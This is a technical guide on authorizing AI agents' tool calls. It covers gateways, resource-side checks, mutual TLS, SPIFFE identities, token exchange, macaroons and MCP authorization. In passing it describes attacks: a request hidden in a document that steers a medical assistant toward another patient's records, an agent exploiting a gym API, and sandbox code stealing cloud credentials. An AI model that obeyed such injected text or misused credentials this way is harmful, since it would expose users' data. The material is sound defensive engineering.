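AWS makes much of the same argument for its own gateway, which it describes as a layer between agents and tools that authorizes every tool call. AWS's *Runtime security best practices* recommends putting a gateway in front of the agent runtime as well. AWS sells the gateway, but the advantages are real and apply equally to a gateway the shop builds itself.

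Checking access at the resource, meaning the service that owns the data, would protect routes the shop's engineers don't know about. A check in the account service would close the twelve gaps listed in the inventory at once and also cover callers that the inventory missed. A gateway alone protects the shop only if its engineers have found and closed every other route, and the previous search showed how easily they can overlook one.

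The account service also holds the ownership records. The gateway must look up an account's owner there, and the result may be out of date by the time the change arrives, for instance if staff have just merged two accounts. The account service can confirm the owner and write the new address in a single database transaction, so the owner can't change between the two steps.

The operator of a public API can rely only on an access check at the resource, because it doesn't control which agents callers use, and a person could call the API without an agent. Jungco (2026), in *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API*, reported that an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude had exploited a flaw in an Australian gym's API and removed a member from a waitlist. The gym's server should have refused the request. Better rules around that agent would not have fixed the API.

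Checking at the resource has drawbacks. If the shop has twenty services, it needs twenty checks, probably written by several teams in different programming languages, and one of them is likely to contain a mistake. The teams have to add each new rule to all twenty. The account service also can't compare the owner with the requester unless the gateway passes on the requester's identity.

For operations that change privileges, the argument for checking access at the resource rather than the gateway is stronger. A mistake in one service's check exposes that service, whereas a route around the gateway exposes every service that relies on it, and the gateway doesn't log calls that bypass it. Most of the gateway's advantages come from writing the rules in one place, and each service can still enforce those rules itself.

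### Combining the two

The shop can keep its rules in a policy service, a separate program that other components query for decisions, such as whether the support agent may change a recovery email for a signed-in customer. The gateway queries the policy service first, so it can refuse most bad calls early and log them. The account service queries it again immediately before changing a record, which adds some delay to each call. The account service also checks ownership itself because it has the data. A shared code library can make the queries, so that each team doesn't have to write its own version.

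Some services can't be changed, and for these the gateway may be the only practical place for a check. The engineers then need a network rule that makes the gateway unavoidable:

- The service accepts connections only from the gateway, and the network blocks all others.
- The agent runtime can open connections only to the gateway and to the model provider.

Both halves deny everything by default, then list exceptions. The first protects the service from the test machine and any other caller nobody has found yet. The second stops the agent from reaching forgotten endpoints on other machines, even if one of its tools can fetch any address.

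Cloud providers already offer much of this. AWS explains that its resource-based policies let a customer attach access rules to an AgentCore runtime and accept requests only from an approved private network. Outgoing connections need separate attention, because AgentCore harness sessions run on the public network by default. AWS also warns that a caller allowed to change a harness's model settings can redirect its signed requests, along with their credentials, to another address. It recommends restricting those settings and limiting which addresses the harness can reach. In October 2026, Strands Agents' *Changelog* announced Strands Box, a sandbox for agents on recent Apple computers. It denies actions by default, restricts network access and keeps secrets outside the agent.

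A network rule, though, controls only which machines can connect, not what they request once connected. The reporting server needs to read customer records, but a rule that lets it connect to the account service also lets it change a recovery email. The shop could give the reporting server a read-only copy of the data instead. It can also send the marketing agent's customer lookups through the gateway and switch off the test machine.

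The rule also doesn't cover the nightly personnel file, which reaches the staff directory through a queue. The shop has to restrict who can write to that queue and make the directory check each role change in the file. A program on the gateway's machine could also get past the rule, because it would share the gateway's address.

### Decision rules for the support agent

The rules below cover calls the support agent makes for a signed-in customer. Staff and nightly jobs need their own rules because they act with different authority. If the customer wants to change a recovery email, the account service is the service that owns the record.

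```
AGENT RUNTIME, before it runs a tool:
    refuse if the model did not write this exact call in this session
    refuse if this call has already run
    refuse if the tool is not on the support agent's list
    send the call and the customer's token to the gateway

TOOL GATEWAY, when a call arrives:
    refuse if the token's issuer, audience, scope or expiry is wrong
    refuse unless POLICY ALLOWS the call
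    send the call to the service that owns the record,
        with proof of the gateway's identity and the customer's

SERVICE THAT OWNS THE RECORD, just before it reads or changes it:
    refuse if the calling service has not proved its identity
    refuse if the calling service is not on the approved list
    refuse if the request has no proof of the customer's identity
    refuse if that customer does not own the record
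    refuse if the operation changes privileges
        and there is no fresh proof that the customer wants this change
    refuse unless POLICY ALLOWS the call
    carry out the operation and log the result

POLICY ALLOWS the call?
    ask the policy service and wait up to half a second
    if it answers "allow", then yes
    if it answers "deny", then no
    if it is down, too slow or returns an error:
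        yes, if the call only reads the status of an order
            and the policy service allowed the same customer
            to make the same call within the last five minutes
        otherwise no
```

These rules move the ownership check from the gateway to the service. Ben's request to change Ana's email now fails there because he doesn't own her account. The test machine's request fails earlier, at the first or second line of the service's rules.

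The last block determines what happens when the policy service is down. Suppose Ana checked her delivery two minutes before the failure. She can check it again, but she can't change her recovery email. The agent should tell her to try the change later. It shouldn't save the request and run it automatically when the service returns, because by then somebody else may have taken over her session, or she may have changed her mind.

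Refusing when no answer arrives is called failing closed. It follows from fail-safe defaults, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, under which a system bases access on permission rather than exclusion, since a missing answer isn't permission. If the shop allowed calls during a failure, an attacker could gain access by overloading the policy service. Under these rules, overloading it gives an attacker no new access, but it blocks every call except a repeat of a recently allowed order check. A shop that can't tolerate that interruption should run several copies of the policy service.

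Under the exception for orders, a customer's old approval may still work for up to five minutes if the shop withdraws permission during a failure. That risk is small enough to accept for a delivery date, particularly since the ownership check still runs each time, but not for a password. The half-second wait and the five-minute limit are examples, and a real shop would choose its own.

If the gateway fails, the agent should lose its tools until the gateway recovers, and customers who need urgent help should go to staff. Engineers under pressure may want to connect the agent directly to the account service in the meantime, but temporary connections easily become permanent, and someone would have to find this one in the next inventory.

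The account service can't follow these rules yet, because the gateway doesn't send it proof of which service is calling or which customer asked for the change. If the engineers turned on the rules today, the service would refuse Ana's requests as well as those from Ben and the test machine.

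## Proving which service is calling

Of the two proofs that the account service lacks, existing standards cover one well, the identity of the calling service.

### Keys, tokens and certificates

The simplest method is a shared API key, a long random string that both services store. The gateway sends the string with each request, and the account service compares it with its own copy. A match proves only that the caller has the string, so if the reporting server uses the same key, the account service can't tell it from the gateway. The ServiceNow flaw showed how dangerous this can be when every customer shares one secret. Because both services hold the key, someone who breaks into the account service can also pose as the gateway to any other service that accepts the same key.

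With a signed token, the receiver no longer holds a secret. An issuer writes a short statement containing the caller's name, an audience and an expiry time, and signs it with a private key only it has. The account service checks the signature with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. A valid signature proves that the issuer made the statement and that nobody has altered it. It doesn't prove that the caller is the service named in the statement, because most signed tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, writes that signed tokens don't normally protect the message sent with them, so a thief could attach a stolen token to a different request.

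Mutual TLS authenticates the calling service when the connection is set up. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and normally only the server presents a certificate, a signed document that links a name to a public key. In mutual TLS the caller also presents a certificate, and proves that it holds the matching private key by signing part of the opening exchange. The private key never crosses the network, so an attacker who records the traffic can't use it to impersonate the caller.

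That proof covers only a single connection. Many companies put a load balancer in front of a service, which decrypts incoming connections and opens new ones behind it. The account service would then have proof of the load balancer's identity but not the gateway's. The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) leaves each organisation to work out how the load balancer should securely pass on the caller's certificate details. If the load balancer uses a request header for this, it has to delete any header of the same name that the caller supplied, or the test machine could write "gateway" there.

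Campbell and colleagues also warn that an attacker might obtain a certificate with the right name from a different certificate authority, or issuer, that the receiver also trusts. They recommend trusting only a few authorities. An internal service like the shop's probably needs only one, run by the shop itself.

A key-bound token works only for a caller that holds a particular private key. Under RFC 8705, the issuer puts a fingerprint of the caller's certificate into the token. The account service compares it with the certificate on the mutual TLS connection and rejects the call if they differ, so a thief who copies the token from a log can't use it. But the token stops working when the caller renews its certificate, so a service with hourly certificates needs new tokens at least every hour.

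Callers that can't use mutual TLS can instead sign a small proof for every request, as Fett, Campbell and colleagues specify in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, the standard RFC 9449. The proof covers the request's method and target address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. It travels inside the request, so a load balancer can pass it along. It does not cover the request body, which would usually contain the account number and the new email address, so TLS still has to protect those. Fett and colleagues state that a valid proof is not enough by itself to justify an access decision.

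| Method | What a valid credential proves | What it leaves open | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared API key | The caller has the string | Which holder of the string is calling | The string, from either end |
| Signed bearer token | The issuer made this statement about a service | Whether the caller is that service | The token, before it expires |
| Mutual TLS | The other end of the connection holds the private key for its certificate | Who is calling through it, if the other end is a proxy | The private key, or control of the caller |
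| Token bound to a certificate | The caller holds the key that the issuer tied to the token | Whether somebody else controls the caller | The token and the private key, or control of the caller |
| Token with a DPoP proof | The key's holder signed for this method and address | Whether the body of the request is the original | The token and the private key, or control of the caller |

None of these service credentials proves which customer the gateway is serving. Ana's and Ben's requests both reach the account service with the same gateway certificate.

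The shop should use mutual TLS for calls between its own services wherever the two ends can connect directly. Vega recommends signed tokens for the remaining cases, such as when a load balancer is in the path or several services share one encrypted connection.

### Issuing an identity with SPIFFE

Mutual TLS doesn't specify how the gateway gets its private key. If an engineer copies the key into a configuration file, the shop has another long-lived secret to protect. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for workload identities, avoids this by having the platform examine the running program and issue an identity based on what it finds.

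SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process in SPIRE, software that implements the standard. SPIRE has a central server that signs certificates and a helper program on every machine. (SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an "agent", though it contains no language model.) For the shop's gateway, the steps would be:

1. **Register the gateway.** An engineer gives the server an identity, such as `spiffe://shop.example/tool-gateway`, and a list of properties that a process must have to receive it. The properties might include the operating-system account it runs under.
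2. **Check the machine.** When the helper starts, it sends the server evidence of which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud this is typically an identity document from AWS, which the server confirms with AWS before giving the helper a certificate of its own.
3. **Prepare the certificates.** The helper receives the registration entries for its own machine and no others. It creates the private keys locally and asks the server to sign the matching certificates.
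4. **Check the process.** The gateway asks the helper for its identity over a local connection, without a password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, looks up that process's properties and compares them with the entries. If they match, it hands over the certificate and private key, along with a trust bundle, the set of authorities whose certificates the gateway should accept.
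5. **Verify the caller.** The gateway opens a mutual TLS connection to the account service. The account service uses its own trust bundle to confirm that the shop's SPIRE server signed the certificate, checks the expiry time, and looks for the gateway's identity on its list of approved callers.
6. **Renew.** The gateway collects a new key and certificate before the old ones expire. Vega gives a default lifetime of one hour, which engineers can change for each identity.

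The resulting certificate proves that a process matching the registration entry requested it on a machine that passed the check. If the entry is too loose, for example if it accepts any process running under a shared operating-system account, another program on that machine can obtain the gateway's identity. The certificate also does not prove that the gateway's code is sound.

Vega puts authorization outside SPIFFE's scope, so the shop has to write its own list of approved callers, and should write one for each operation. Only the gateway may request a change to a recovery email, and the reporting server may only read records. The test machine gets no identity. SPIFFE's guidance is to keep test and production systems in separate trust domains, each with its own root keys. Then, even if somebody later gave the test machine a test certificate, the production account service would reject it.

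These lists close the twelve gaps that came from trusting internal addresses. The two gaps in the staff directory remain, because mutual TLS would identify the queue but not the program that wrote the message. The reporting server would have to sign each message to prove its identity to the directory.

### Whether an agent needs its own identity

In the shop, the gateway also has to identify the program calling it. If the support agent and the marketing agent both ran on one runtime service, and only the runtime had an identity, calls from both agents would come with the same certificate. The gateway then couldn't give the marketing agent a shorter list of tools.

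SPIFFE defines a workload as a single piece of software, deployed with a particular configuration for a single purpose. Two agents with different instructions, tools and purposes are two workloads by that definition, even if they use the same model and runtime code. If a runtime hosts only one agent, the runtime's identity is enough to identify that agent.

A separate identity is only useful if the other agent can't take it. SPIFFE assumes workloads are isolated well enough that one can't steal another's credentials, and leaves that isolation to whoever runs them. Two agents in the same process aren't isolated this well, because code in the process may be able to read both keys. The shop should give each agent its own process, or preferably its own container. If the agents share a process, the runtime can attach a signed statement of which agent made each call, but then the gateway depends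 on the runtime to identify the agent correctly. In either case, the runtime software holds the key and keeps it out of the model's input.

The case for giving each run its own identity is weaker. A run is one piece of work, such as handling Ana's conversation. With an identity for each run, the shop could cancel one run without stopping the others, and a stolen credential would cover only one conversation. But a shop with 10,000 conversations a day would have to create and remove 10,000 registration entries daily. These runs all use the same program and configuration, and SPIFFE's definition allows one workload to include many instances doing the same task. The runs differ in which customer they serve, and a service identity doesn't establish that. For the support agent, one identity and a run number in the logs should be enough.

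Each run that executes code written by the model should have its own sandbox, and any credential it needs should work only for that run. No engineer has reviewed that code, and two runs of the same agent may do quite different things.

### How long a stolen credential works

Short lifetimes are the main defence against credential leaks that nobody has noticed. If a credential works for a time L and a thief copies it at a random moment in that period, the time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to L, so the thief can use it for L/2 on average.

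| Credential | Average time usable after theft | Longest time | Chance that a copy in a log still works a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key replaced every 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 99% (89 in 90) |
| One-hour certificate | 30 minutes | 1 hour | None |
| 10-minute credential | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | None |

Moving from the 90-day key to the 10-minute credential cuts the average exposure by a factor of 12,960. The log column matters at least as much in practice, because people often find leaked secrets in old logs and backups, long after a short-lived credential would have expired. (The table assumes that a certificate's private key leaked with it, since the certificate alone is public.)

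The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The theft is equally likely at any moment in the credential's life. If keys tend to leak while engineers are installing them, the thief gets nearly the full 90 days.
- Nobody notices the theft and cancels the credential early. Early detection shortens the exposure, and helps the long-lived key most.
- The shop really does replace the key on schedule, and the old key stops working at that moment. A key that nobody gets round to replacing has no upper limit.
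- The replacement arrives exactly at expiry. SPIFFE workloads can renew earlier, which leaves the old certificate valid for a while. If the gateway replaces a 10-minute credential after five minutes, a thief who copies the current one has between five and ten minutes left, or 7.5 on average.
- The thief steals one copy and can't come back for the next. Somebody who still controls the gateway's machine can collect each new credential as it arrives.

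A program can also do a lot of damage in the five minutes before a stolen credential expires. At one request a second, a thief could change 300 recovery emails, and the changes would remain after the credential expired. The list of approved operations limits what the thief can do in that time.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent's code

A thief can most easily return for the next credential when credentials are in the same place as code the agent runs. A flaw in Amazon's AgentCore, separate from the one in its harness, is an example. AgentCore's Code Interpreter is a sandbox for running an agent's code. AWS publishes a Python toolkit with a function that installs packages in that sandbox by name.

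AWS disclosed in a bulletin of 23 July, *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), that the function didn't handle package names safely. An authenticated remote user might have been able to run arbitrary commands in the sandbox by supplying a specially written name. Smith's *A Package Name Was All It Took* (2026) reports that AWS had to repair the function twice. Sergio Garcia of the security company BeyondTrust found the original flaw, and AWS released a stricter check on names in April. Garcia then found a name that passed the new check and still ran a command. Version 1.18.1, released in July, fixed the flaw by making the sandbox read every package name as plain text. AWS advises customers who can't upgrade not to pass names from a model or any other untrusted source to the function.

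The sandbox is meant to run commands, and it did contain them. The damage depended on the role, if any, that the customer had attached to the interpreter. A role gives the interpreter's code permission to use other AWS services. If one was attached, Smith explains, the injected commands could take its temporary credentials and use all its permissions. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* describes how AgentCore makes this possible by supplying the role's credentials inside the same small virtual machine that runs the agent's code.

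Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reports that cutting off the sandbox's network access doesn't sufficiently protect those credentials either, because an interpreter in the restricted network mode could still reach some AWS services, including file storage. Short lifetimes don't help much, because code that stays in the sandbox can request fresh credentials. Key-bound tokens have the same weakness, because malicious code running inside the caller can use the caller's key to sign proofs. Fett and colleagues acknowledge this attack but treat it as out of scope.

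The safer arrangement is to keep the credentials in a separate program outside the sandbox:

1. The agent's code sends that program a request for a specific operation, with no credential attached.
2. The outside program checks that this run may perform the operation with these values.
3. It adds the credential, makes the call and returns only the result.

Malicious code in the sandbox can still request anything the run is allowed to do, but it can't take the credential elsewhere or use permissions that the outside program doesn't expose. That program has to check each request properly, which Vercel's relay failed to do. A team that uses SPIRE should also block the sandbox from connecting to the local helper, because the helper gives an identity to any process that matches a registration entry.

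If the code needs a role inside the sandbox, the engineers should assume an attacker will get everything the role permits, and should limit the role to only the files or records the task requires.

### Default keys and the LiteLLM study

All of this assumes that the receiving service checks the credential. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway between a company's applications and its model providers. It can hold the company's key for every provider and connect agents to internal tools through the Model Context Protocol. In *Off Guard*, a study the security company Wiz published on 9 September, Shriki (2026) found LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments in Wiz's data.

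In February, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet and found that 9.6% accepted the default administrator key or required no key. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 191 of these 294 gateways had no key set and the other 103 still used the example key from LiteLLM's setup guide. There is no current figure. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 instances, but Wiz believes that most were test systems or honeypots (decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers). The study covers only gateways exposed to the internet, so the share among gateways on internal networks could be higher or lower.

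A missing key was so serious because the key was both the administrator's credential and the setting that switched authentication on. In versions before 1.82.0-stable, a gateway started without a key gave every caller full administrator rights. LiteLLM's security policy treats a missing key as the operator's mistake, not a vulnerability. That is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, but giving every caller full rights is a poor default. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a gateway with no key should refuse to start, or at least refuse every call.

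Wiz also described a flaw that affected gateways with a proper key. LiteLLM's endpoint for tools had its own authentication code, which was meant to accept either a LiteLLM key or a token to forward to an outside provider such as GitHub. According to Shriki, when a credential failed the LiteLLM check, the code treated it as an outside token and let the caller in with an empty identity, without checking whether the credential was valid anywhere. An outsider could therefore open a session and call tools, but only on tool servers that the empty identity could reach, such as those the company had opened to all users. Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of gateways.

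OSV's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, dates the disclosure to 8 July and rates its severity 8.8 out of 10. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.84.0. According to the *v1.84.0* release notes, the code no longer treats a failed key check as a token to forward and no longer returns an empty identity. The release also requires authentication by default on pass-through endpoints, which forward requests to other addresses and were previously open unless the operator configured them otherwise. For teams that couldn't upgrade at once, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026) recommended blocking the tool endpoints at a proxy in front of the gateway.

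Many operators evidently upgraded late or not at all. In *May Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaffer, urged users to install the next version, 1.84.1, which included the recent security fixes. Months later, Wiz's honeypots recorded attackers using the flaw, and CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported LiteLLM among the additions on 4 September.

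LiteLLM 1.84.0 is no longer a safe choice. In October, Palmer (2026) reported two other LiteLLM flaws in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*. On 6 December, OffSeq's *BerriAI LiteLLM before 1.103.10* (2026) listed a critical flaw that lets an outsider read files without signing in. Versions 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5 fix it.

The new certificates would not protect against a similar flaw in the shop's gateway. A stranger could send the gateway a worthless token and ask for a change to Ana's recovery email. The gateway would forward the request over mutual TLS, and the account service would correctly verify that the gateway was calling. The account service would refuse the change only if it also required proof that Ana was the customer.

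## Carrying the user's authority through each hop

The gateway uses the same certificate for every customer, so the account service needs proof of the customer's identity as well as the caller's, and it must use both in a single authorization decision.

If the service checked only the caller, it would change any record the gateway named, which is the confused deputy problem again. If it checked only the customer, any program holding Ana's token could use all her rights. For example, the marketing agent might legitimately hold her token to show her a personal discount. It could then use the token to change her recovery email, because Ana is allowed to make that change, even though she never asked the agent to make it.

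The permitted action should therefore lie within the authority of both. Let U be the set of pairs, each an operation and a record, that the user is entitled to, and S the set that the calling service may perform for its users. The account service carries out a request only if

(operation, record) ∈ U ∩ S.

Suppose Ana is allowed to change her own recovery email and close her own account, while the gateway is allowed to change any customer's recovery email but not to close accounts. Ana can change her recovery email through the gateway. She can't use it to close her account, because the gateway lacks that permission, or to change Ben's recovery email, because she lacks that permission herself. A request can do only what the user and every service in the chain are allowed to do, so each further service can reduce the request's authority but never increase it. Security engineers call this attenuation.

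### Quarkslab's two endpoints

Quarkslab's mock medical assistant shows how much the customer's half of the rule achieves. Its two chat endpoints used the same patient database, but only one endpoint's tool checked the patient number from the model against the logged-in patient.

The endpoint without that check required a login, so the application had identified the person chatting as John Doe, patient 1, but the tool didn't use that information. Quarkslab tested the repaired tool by again hiding the request in a document. The tool rejected the request, even though its original instructions were still in place and didn't tell the model to keep to the logged-in patient.

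Quarkslab used one small, older model and reported no repeated trials, so the demonstration doesn't show how often such attacks work. The refusal doesn't depend on the model, though, because ordinary code makes the comparison after the model chooses a number.

Quarkslab also gives a shorter fix, which removes the patient number from the tool's arguments and identifies the patient from the session, so the model can't supply the wrong number. The shop can do the same by having its tool accept only the new address and get the account from the customer's token. Staff work on other people's accounts, so a tool for them would still need the account number and the check.

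Both repairs work only if the tool can access the login session. The shop's account service runs on a different machine and has no session, so the shop has to send it the customer's identity in a form the service can verify.

### Four ways to pass authority on

The easiest design gives the gateway a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, and lets that account change any customer's record. The account service then receives no information about Ana and has to rely on the gateway's checks. peteski22 (2025), in *MCPs identity crisis*, found fixed credentials like this in the setup instructions for official tool servers. Grafana's instructions used a service-account token, Stripe's a secret key, and GitHub's a personal access token. A personal access token is reasonable on its owner's laptop, but on a shared server everybody would act as its owner. Stacklok's *MCP server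 authorization for downstream access* warns that shared credentials also erase the record of who made each request.

With token passthrough, the gateway forwards Ana's token unchanged. This takes almost no work and gets her identity to the account service. But the token works at both services only if its audience covers both or one of them ignores the audience. A thief who steals it from either service can then use it at the other, with its full scope. *ADR-005* (2025), a design record from an open-source tool server for the file-sharing platform Nextcloud, reports that the server was sending tokens meant for itself to Nextcloud's APIs. An earlier design record had included passthrough as a supported mode. The fix made the server check that it was each token's intended audience and made token requests name their target.

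Token exchange, defined in the 2020 internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), replaces the token at each hop. The gateway sends Ana's token to a token service, proves its own identity, and asks for a new token for the account service. The new token can name both Ana as the user and the gateway as the acting service, which the intersection rule requires. The token service can also refuse the request or grant less access than the gateway asked for. However, every hop needs an extra call, and nothing works if the token service is down.

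Capability tokens avoid that call by letting the holder narrow a token without asking the issuer. The best-known design is the macaroon, which researchers at Google and their collaborators introduced in 2014. It uses a keyed hash, written HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short fingerprint that nobody can compute without the key. The issuer holds a secret key K and starts a chain from the token's identifier:

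s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, first restriction)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, second restriction)

A holder with s₀ can add the restriction "only Ana's account" by computing s₁. It then passes on the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. The recipient can add "only before 10:22" in the same way, but it can't remove the first restriction, because that requires s₀, which nobody can compute from s₁. The receiving service recomputes the chain from K and checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

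Macaroons are close to the capabilities that Hardy preferred, because the token itself carries the permission. Their weakness is that any service that can verify a macaroon with the shared key K can also create one. Later designs such as Biscuit use public-key signatures, so a service can verify tokens but not issue them. Both kinds are normally bearer tokens, so a thief can use even a narrowed token for any request that its restrictions allow.

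| Design | What the account service can verify | Who can narrow the authority | What somebody who controls the gateway can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service account | The gateway is calling | Only whoever configures the account | Change any customer's record |
| Token passthrough | Ana's token is genuine | Nobody along the way | Use the tokens it holds at every service that accepts them |
| Token exchange | Ana is the user and the gateway is acting for her | The token service, at each hop | Act for customers whose tokens it holds, within the gateway's own limits |
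| Capability token | The token permits this action | Any holder | Use the capabilities it holds |

The last column shows the main benefit of no longer using the service account. If the shop has 500,000 customers and 10,000 conversations a day, spread evenly, and each conversation brings a one-hour token, the gateway holds about 417 valid tokens at any moment (10,000 ÷ 24). An intruder could abuse those tokens, and new ones as they arrived, but could not reach all 500,000 accounts at once.

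The shop's engineers choose token exchange because they already run a sign-in system that can issue the tokens and want one place to decide which service may act for whom. Capability tokens would suit an agent that starts many short-lived sub-agents and needs to give each a small part of its authority.

### The support agent's request over three hops

Ana signs in at 10:00 and gets a token that lasts an hour. At 10:20 she asks the agent to change her recovery email. The trace starts when the runtime sends the model's call to the gateway.

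| Token field | Runtime to gateway | Gateway to account service | Account service to mail service |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Acting service | Not in the token; the runtime proves its identity on the connection | Tool gateway | Account service |
| Audience | Tool gateway | Account service | Mail service |
| Scope | Read orders; change a recovery email | Change a recovery email | Send the notice of that change |
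| Expiry | 11:00 | 10:22 | 10:22 |
| Transaction number | None yet | 7301 | 7301 |

The first token is the one Ana received when she signed in. The gateway exchanges it for the second, and the account service exchanges the second for the third. RFC 8693 leaves much of the issuing policy to the token service, so the shop writes its own:

```
TOKEN SERVICE, when a service asks to exchange a token:
    refuse if the requesting service has not proved its identity
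    refuse if the old token has a bad signature or has expired
    refuse if the old token's audience is not the requesting service
    refuse if the requesting service may not call the service it names
    refuse if the requested scope exceeds the old token's scope
    issue a token with
        the same user
        the requesting service as the acting service
        the named service as the only audience
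        the old transaction number, or a new one if there is none
        an expiry within two minutes, and no later than the old token's
```

The audience line stops a service from exchanging a token it picked up by accident or theft. The token service can't apply the scope line just by comparing two lists of words, because "send the notice of that change" isn't literally part of "change a recovery email". The engineers have to specify that permission to make the change includes permission to send its notice, but not to use the mail service for anything else.

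Token exchange doesn't include a transaction number, so the shop borrows that idea from a draft standard, *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026). Every service logs the number, so an investigator can follow Ana's request from the gateway to the notice.

RFC 8693 also allows a token to list earlier acting services, so the second token could record that the support agent called the gateway. But *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier names are for information only, and that the standard defines no way to validate the path across several exchanges. The account service should therefore base its decision on Ana and the gateway, and let the gateway enforce the support agent's list of tools.

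#### What the receiver checks

The account service makes these checks in order and stops at the first failure:

1. The caller has proved its identity through mutual TLS and is on the approved list for this operation.
2. The token has a valid signature from the shop's token service.
3. The token's audience is the account service.
4. The token hasn't expired.
5. The acting service in the token is the service on the other end of the connection.
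6. The scope covers the operation.
7. The user in the token owns the record in the call.
8. The account service hasn't already carried out this operation under this transaction number.

The service has to check the signature before the other fields because, until then, anyone could have written them. The fifth check gives some protection against stolen tokens. If the reporting server copied the gateway's token from a log, it would have to present the token over its own connection, where the names wouldn't match.

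The last check stops anyone from replaying a valid request. Tulshibagwale and colleagues recognise that this check isn't always feasible when several copies of a service run without shared storage. It is easy for the account service, which can save the transaction number in the same database transaction as the new address. If the gateway retries after a network fault, the account service returns the earlier result without making the change again.

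After these checks, the service still queries the policy service and requires fresh proof for a change this serious, as the earlier decision rules require. The mail service runs the same checks but looks for its own name as the audience, and the gateway runs only the checks that apply to a sign-in token.

#### Four refusals

| Attempt | What fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Because of a bug, the gateway forwards Ana's original token to the account service | The audience is the gateway | The account service refuses at check 3 |
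| The gateway asks for a token that also permits setting a new password | Ana's token doesn't include that scope | The token service refuses, and the account service never receives a call |
| A fault delays the gateway's call until 10:25 | The token expired at 10:22 | The account service refuses at check 4 |
| Ben signs in as himself and the model names Ana's account | Ben doesn't own the record | The account service refuses at check 7 |

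In the third case, the gateway can exchange Ana's original token again because that token is valid until 11:00. It shouldn't do this automatically if the delay was long enough for Ana to have given up or tried another way. Ben's tokens are valid in every field, so only the ownership check stops the attempt in the last row.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The shop wrote the software on both sides of its gateway's connections, but a team that uses other companies' tool servers depends on a shared standard, usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The MCP project announced on its blog a new version of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, with stronger authorization rules.

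The audience rules in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) build on *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707), which lets a client name the service it wants a token for. According to the project's official site, clients must send that name in every authorization and token request, even if the authorization server, which issues the tokens, doesn't support resource indicators. The tool server must then check that the token was issued for it. An invalid or expired token gets a 401 response, the standard web code for failed authentication. If the token is valid but its scope is too narrow, the server should respond with a 403 and list the scopes the operation needs.

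The site's draft text bans passthrough with the rule that servers "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens". The Model Context Protocol's security guide gives several reasons:

- A service may limit how often each client can call it, or inspect requests before acting on them. A client that can use its token directly at the next service avoids those controls.
- The next service's logs may attribute the call to the wrong program, which makes an incident hard to investigate.
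- If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use it at the others.
- A server that only forwards requests today may need controls of its own later, and separate audiences make those easier to add.

These rules have limits even on the first hop. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, RFC 8707 ties a token to its audience only when the authorization server supports it. Authorization is also optional in MCP, and a tool server that runs on the user's machine normally takes its credentials from the local environment instead.

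The specification leaves most of the design beyond the tool server open. A server that calls another API may act as a client of that API, using a separate token issued by the API's authorization server. The core specification doesn't define how the server gets a token that still represents the user, or what a third service should receive. A server could check Ana's token correctly, then call the account service using a service account with full access, and still comply with the specification.

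peteski22 criticised the June 2025 version for this combination: it banned passthrough without offering a standard replacement, so developers predictably turned to fixed credentials. The criticism still applies. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, lists six refinements in the current version, including better ways to find the right authorization server and clearer guidance on long-running work. They concern the relationship between clients, tool servers and authorization servers, and none of them supplies the missing method for later hops. Within its own network, a company can supply that method with token exchange.

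### Transaction tokens and the agent drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, is working on a standard for those later hops. In the design by Tulshibagwale and colleagues, the first service behind the public entrance exchanges the user's token for a transaction token, a signed record of one piece of work. It lists the user, the purpose, the service that requested the token and the expiry time, which should be at most minutes away. It can also include the details of the request, such as an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares in the draft's example. No later service can change that number without invalidating the signature.

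For the shop, this would protect the new email address. An ordinary exchanged token proves that Ana may change her recovery email, but a faulty gateway could still replace the address she asked for. If the token service wrote the address into the token when the request first arrived, the account service could compare it with the address it received from the gateway. The protection starts only then, so a gateway that had already supplied the wrong address would get a token for that address.

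A transaction token's audience is the whole trust domain, the group of systems that share one set of security rules, and each service forwards the token unchanged. This resembles the passthrough that MCP forbids, but a transaction token is designed to be forwarded. It lasts a very short time, covers one transaction, and must not serve as an ordinary access token or as proof of which service is calling. Forwarding still gives up some protection, because the mail service would receive a token that the account service also accepts, whereas a token from the shop's per-hop exchange works only at the mail service. The account service would have to rely on its list of approved callers, the fixed details and the transaction number to stop misuse.

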